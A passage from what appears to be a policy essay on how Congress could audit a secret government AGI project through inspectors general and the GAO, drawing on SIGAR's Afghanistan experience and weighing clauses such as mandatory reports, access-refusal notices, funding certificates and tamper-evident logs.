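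A host department's IG already has secure offices and staff with clearances, which should make it easier to give those staff access to the project. A new special IG would be an outsider and would have to ask for everything. If several IGs oversee the project, it is more likely that at least one of them will hear about a hidden part of it. The GAO adds little here because it depends on the IG for most of its access.

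A large IG's office that loses staff can reassign people from other work. A special IG has one small budget and would have to recruit all its AI specialists, though SIGAR's law allowed temporary hiring outside some of the usual rules. The GAO's budget does not pass through the department that runs the project, so an administration would find it hard to underfund both the GAO and the IG working with it.

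None of the four arrangements deals well with reports that nobody acts on, though a special IG or joint group at least produces regular public reports, and the GAO could keep pressing Congress about old findings. Congress could improve all four by requiring the project to respond to the auditor's recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Energy Department must do this for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that oversees its nuclear weapons sites, although the department may reject what the board recommends. A written rejection would give Congress something specific to ask about.

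The pairing looks the most durable, mainly because no single official could dismiss both auditors or cut both budgets. Its clearest weakness is that an agency head could still stop the IG's half of the work. Congress could fix that by barring agency heads from prohibiting the IG's work, as it did for SIGAR.

### Which clauses work without the President?

Congress might have to write the law in a hurry. Forethought expects that officials would probably design a government AI project in response to a crisis and would then favor existing templates. It suggests using the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass and can add other provisions to. Congress created SIGAR in one defense bill and set its closing date in another.

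**Fixed-date reports** depend least on the President, because the law puts the duty on the IG. SIGAR sent Congress 68 quarterly reports. The law specified their contents, including each project's costs so far and the estimated cost of finishing it, whereas section 419 requires only "a report". A law for an AGI project could require a list of the largest training runs, the test results behind each decision to proceed, and every refused request for information. If a report didn't arrive, Congress would know something was wrong. But an IG cannot report information that nobody will provide. In July 2025, the State Department office that handles foreign aid told SIGAR it "has no equity" in explaining why the department had ended aid programs, according to SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2025).

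**Automatic notice of refused access** would also work without the President's help, if the IG were willing to send it. SIGAR had to notify Congress "without delay", but only once it judged a refusal unreasonable. It sent its first requests about the Afghan government's collapse in October 2021 and notified Congress in June 2022. If it had been required to give notice after 15 days without a proper answer, it would have notified Congress in November 2021.

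An automatic rule would also spare the IG the risky choice of whether to complain to Congress. René Rocque, the acting Education IG, lost her post less than two weeks after she complained to Congress, according to Just Security. A President might still blame an IG for a notice the law required, as Michael Atkinson's case suggests. In his first term, Trump also asserted that he could stop the special IG for pandemic recovery from reporting obstruction to Congress without "presidential supervision". Congress could therefore require the notice to go to the GAO at the same time, so that intercepting one letter would not suppress it.

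**Releasing money only after the auditor issues a certificate** would put the most pressure on a project. Just Security describes a milder version, in which Congress used the funding of the Commerce Department's general counsel to make the department give its IG records it had threatened to withhold. The President cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not released, so this condition would give an uncooperative administration a reason to cooperate.

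It also gives the administration a reason to replace the IG with someone who will sign. An auditor who could stop the project by withholding a signature would start to look like one of its managers, which would make the clause harder to defend in court. Congress could reduce both problems by having the IG certify only a fact, such as whether the project had provided the access the law requires, rather than judge whether the project was safe. The clause could withhold money for expansion while leaving security and safety staff funded, and let Congress release the withheld money by a vote.

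**Admission by law** would require the project to read in the IG and a set number of staff before it starts work. This would help against a slow or hostile manager. It would work less well against the President, who might claim a constitutional right to decide who sees national security secrets, and whose officials would still have to grant access. Its main value would be to make a refusal obvious, since everyone would know from the first day that the IG was supposed to be there. The law should also entitle the IG to a complete list of the project's models and restricted compartments, to make it harder to hide a smaller project inside the main one.

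**Protected complaint routes** depend partly on the President, because his officials can still punish a whistleblower and leave the courts to rule on it later. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. She would let a representative speak for the employee to preserve anonymity. She also suggests that internal auditors sit on the panel, but an IG who did so might later have to audit the panel's decisions. It would be safer to send the IG a copy of every complaint and its outcome instead.

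She also points out a gap in the law that protects contractors' employees. The law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which may be hard to prove for a model that has not yet harmed anyone. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress could also state that the urgent concern procedure covers the project whichever agency houses it, so that an engineer at an Energy Department laboratory has the same route to Congress as one at the NSA.

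**Tamper-evident logs** require the project's cooperation at the start, but less of it later. Each entry in such a log includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes or deletes an entry, the later codes no longer match. The project could recalculate the later codes to hide the change, but the new codes would differ from any that an auditor had already copied. The codes reveal practically nothing about the entries, so the GAO could keep copies without seeing any secrets.

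Logs would also remain when staff leave. In 2025 the State Department told SIGAR that it could not supply some records because the people responsible had left. But a log shows only what happened on the machines that keep it, and someone could run a copy of the model elsewhere. Forethought wants systems that automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to an oversight body, perhaps a court or a congressional committee. An IG would probably have to sort the flags first, since Anthropic's search of its own transcripts produced millions of them.

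### The case against a strong auditor

Every person who learns about a secret project adds some risk of a leak, and an auditor's files on its security weaknesses would be extremely useful to a spy. The IG could reduce the risk by keeping those files on the project's own secure systems and admitting only a small, named team, but this would make it harder to bring in enough specialists. Officials sometimes exaggerate the danger of leaks, though. The military's quick reversal in 2015 suggests that much of what it withheld from SIGAR's readers did not need to be secret.

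An audit could also slow the project while a rival country catches up. Forethought accepts that some of its proposals might delay the government's use of AI, and writes that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". Auditors mostly read records of what has already happened, so their work need not hold up training. It does take up staff time, and American embassy officials in Kabul sometimes treated SIGAR's investigations as a distraction. Only the certificate clause could directly delay the project, and only if the project had refused access. A race also makes the audit more useful, because leaders who fear losing are more likely to accept a dangerous shortcut.

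Voters elect the President but not an IG, which is a serious argument against letting an IG decide whether a model is safe enough to use. The argument is much weaker against an IG who only writes reports, since voters also elect the Congress that reads them. If the project is secret, voters cannot hold the President responsible for it unless somebody outside his chain of command finds out what happened.

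The project could also capture its auditor. A special IG would be most at risk, because the whole office would depend on one project for its information and its staff might hope to work for the project's AI companies afterwards. SIGAR's record is mildly reassuring, because it criticized reconstruction spending until it closed, even though its law tied the office's survival to the flow of that money. Congress could limit moves between the auditor and the companies and require staff to rotate, but both rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. A second auditor in the GAO would be a better safeguard, because it would have less to lose by criticizing the first auditor.

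A more basic criticism is that an IG lends a project false legitimacy. Leaders could tell Congress that an independent official was watching, even if that official saw little and changed nothing. SIGAR's history partly supports this criticism, because much of the roughly $148 billion for rebuilding Afghanistan was paid out while SIGAR was publishing warnings every quarter. Officials can also misuse a critical report, as Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's spokesman did with the findings about Signal.

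Removing the IG would probably not lead to tougher scrutiny. Reporters and courts could examine much of what happened in Afghanistan, but they would see very little of a secret AGI project, and Congress would have to rely on what the project's leaders told it. Even an ignored report leaves evidence that a later Congress can use. This argument holds only if the IG is honest about what the office could not see. Financial auditors issue a formal statement, called a disclaimer of opinion, when they cannot get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Congress could require the IG to include one in any report where it applied. An IG who was too deferential might still leave it out, and then the critics would be right, because Congress would be safer knowing that it had no auditor.
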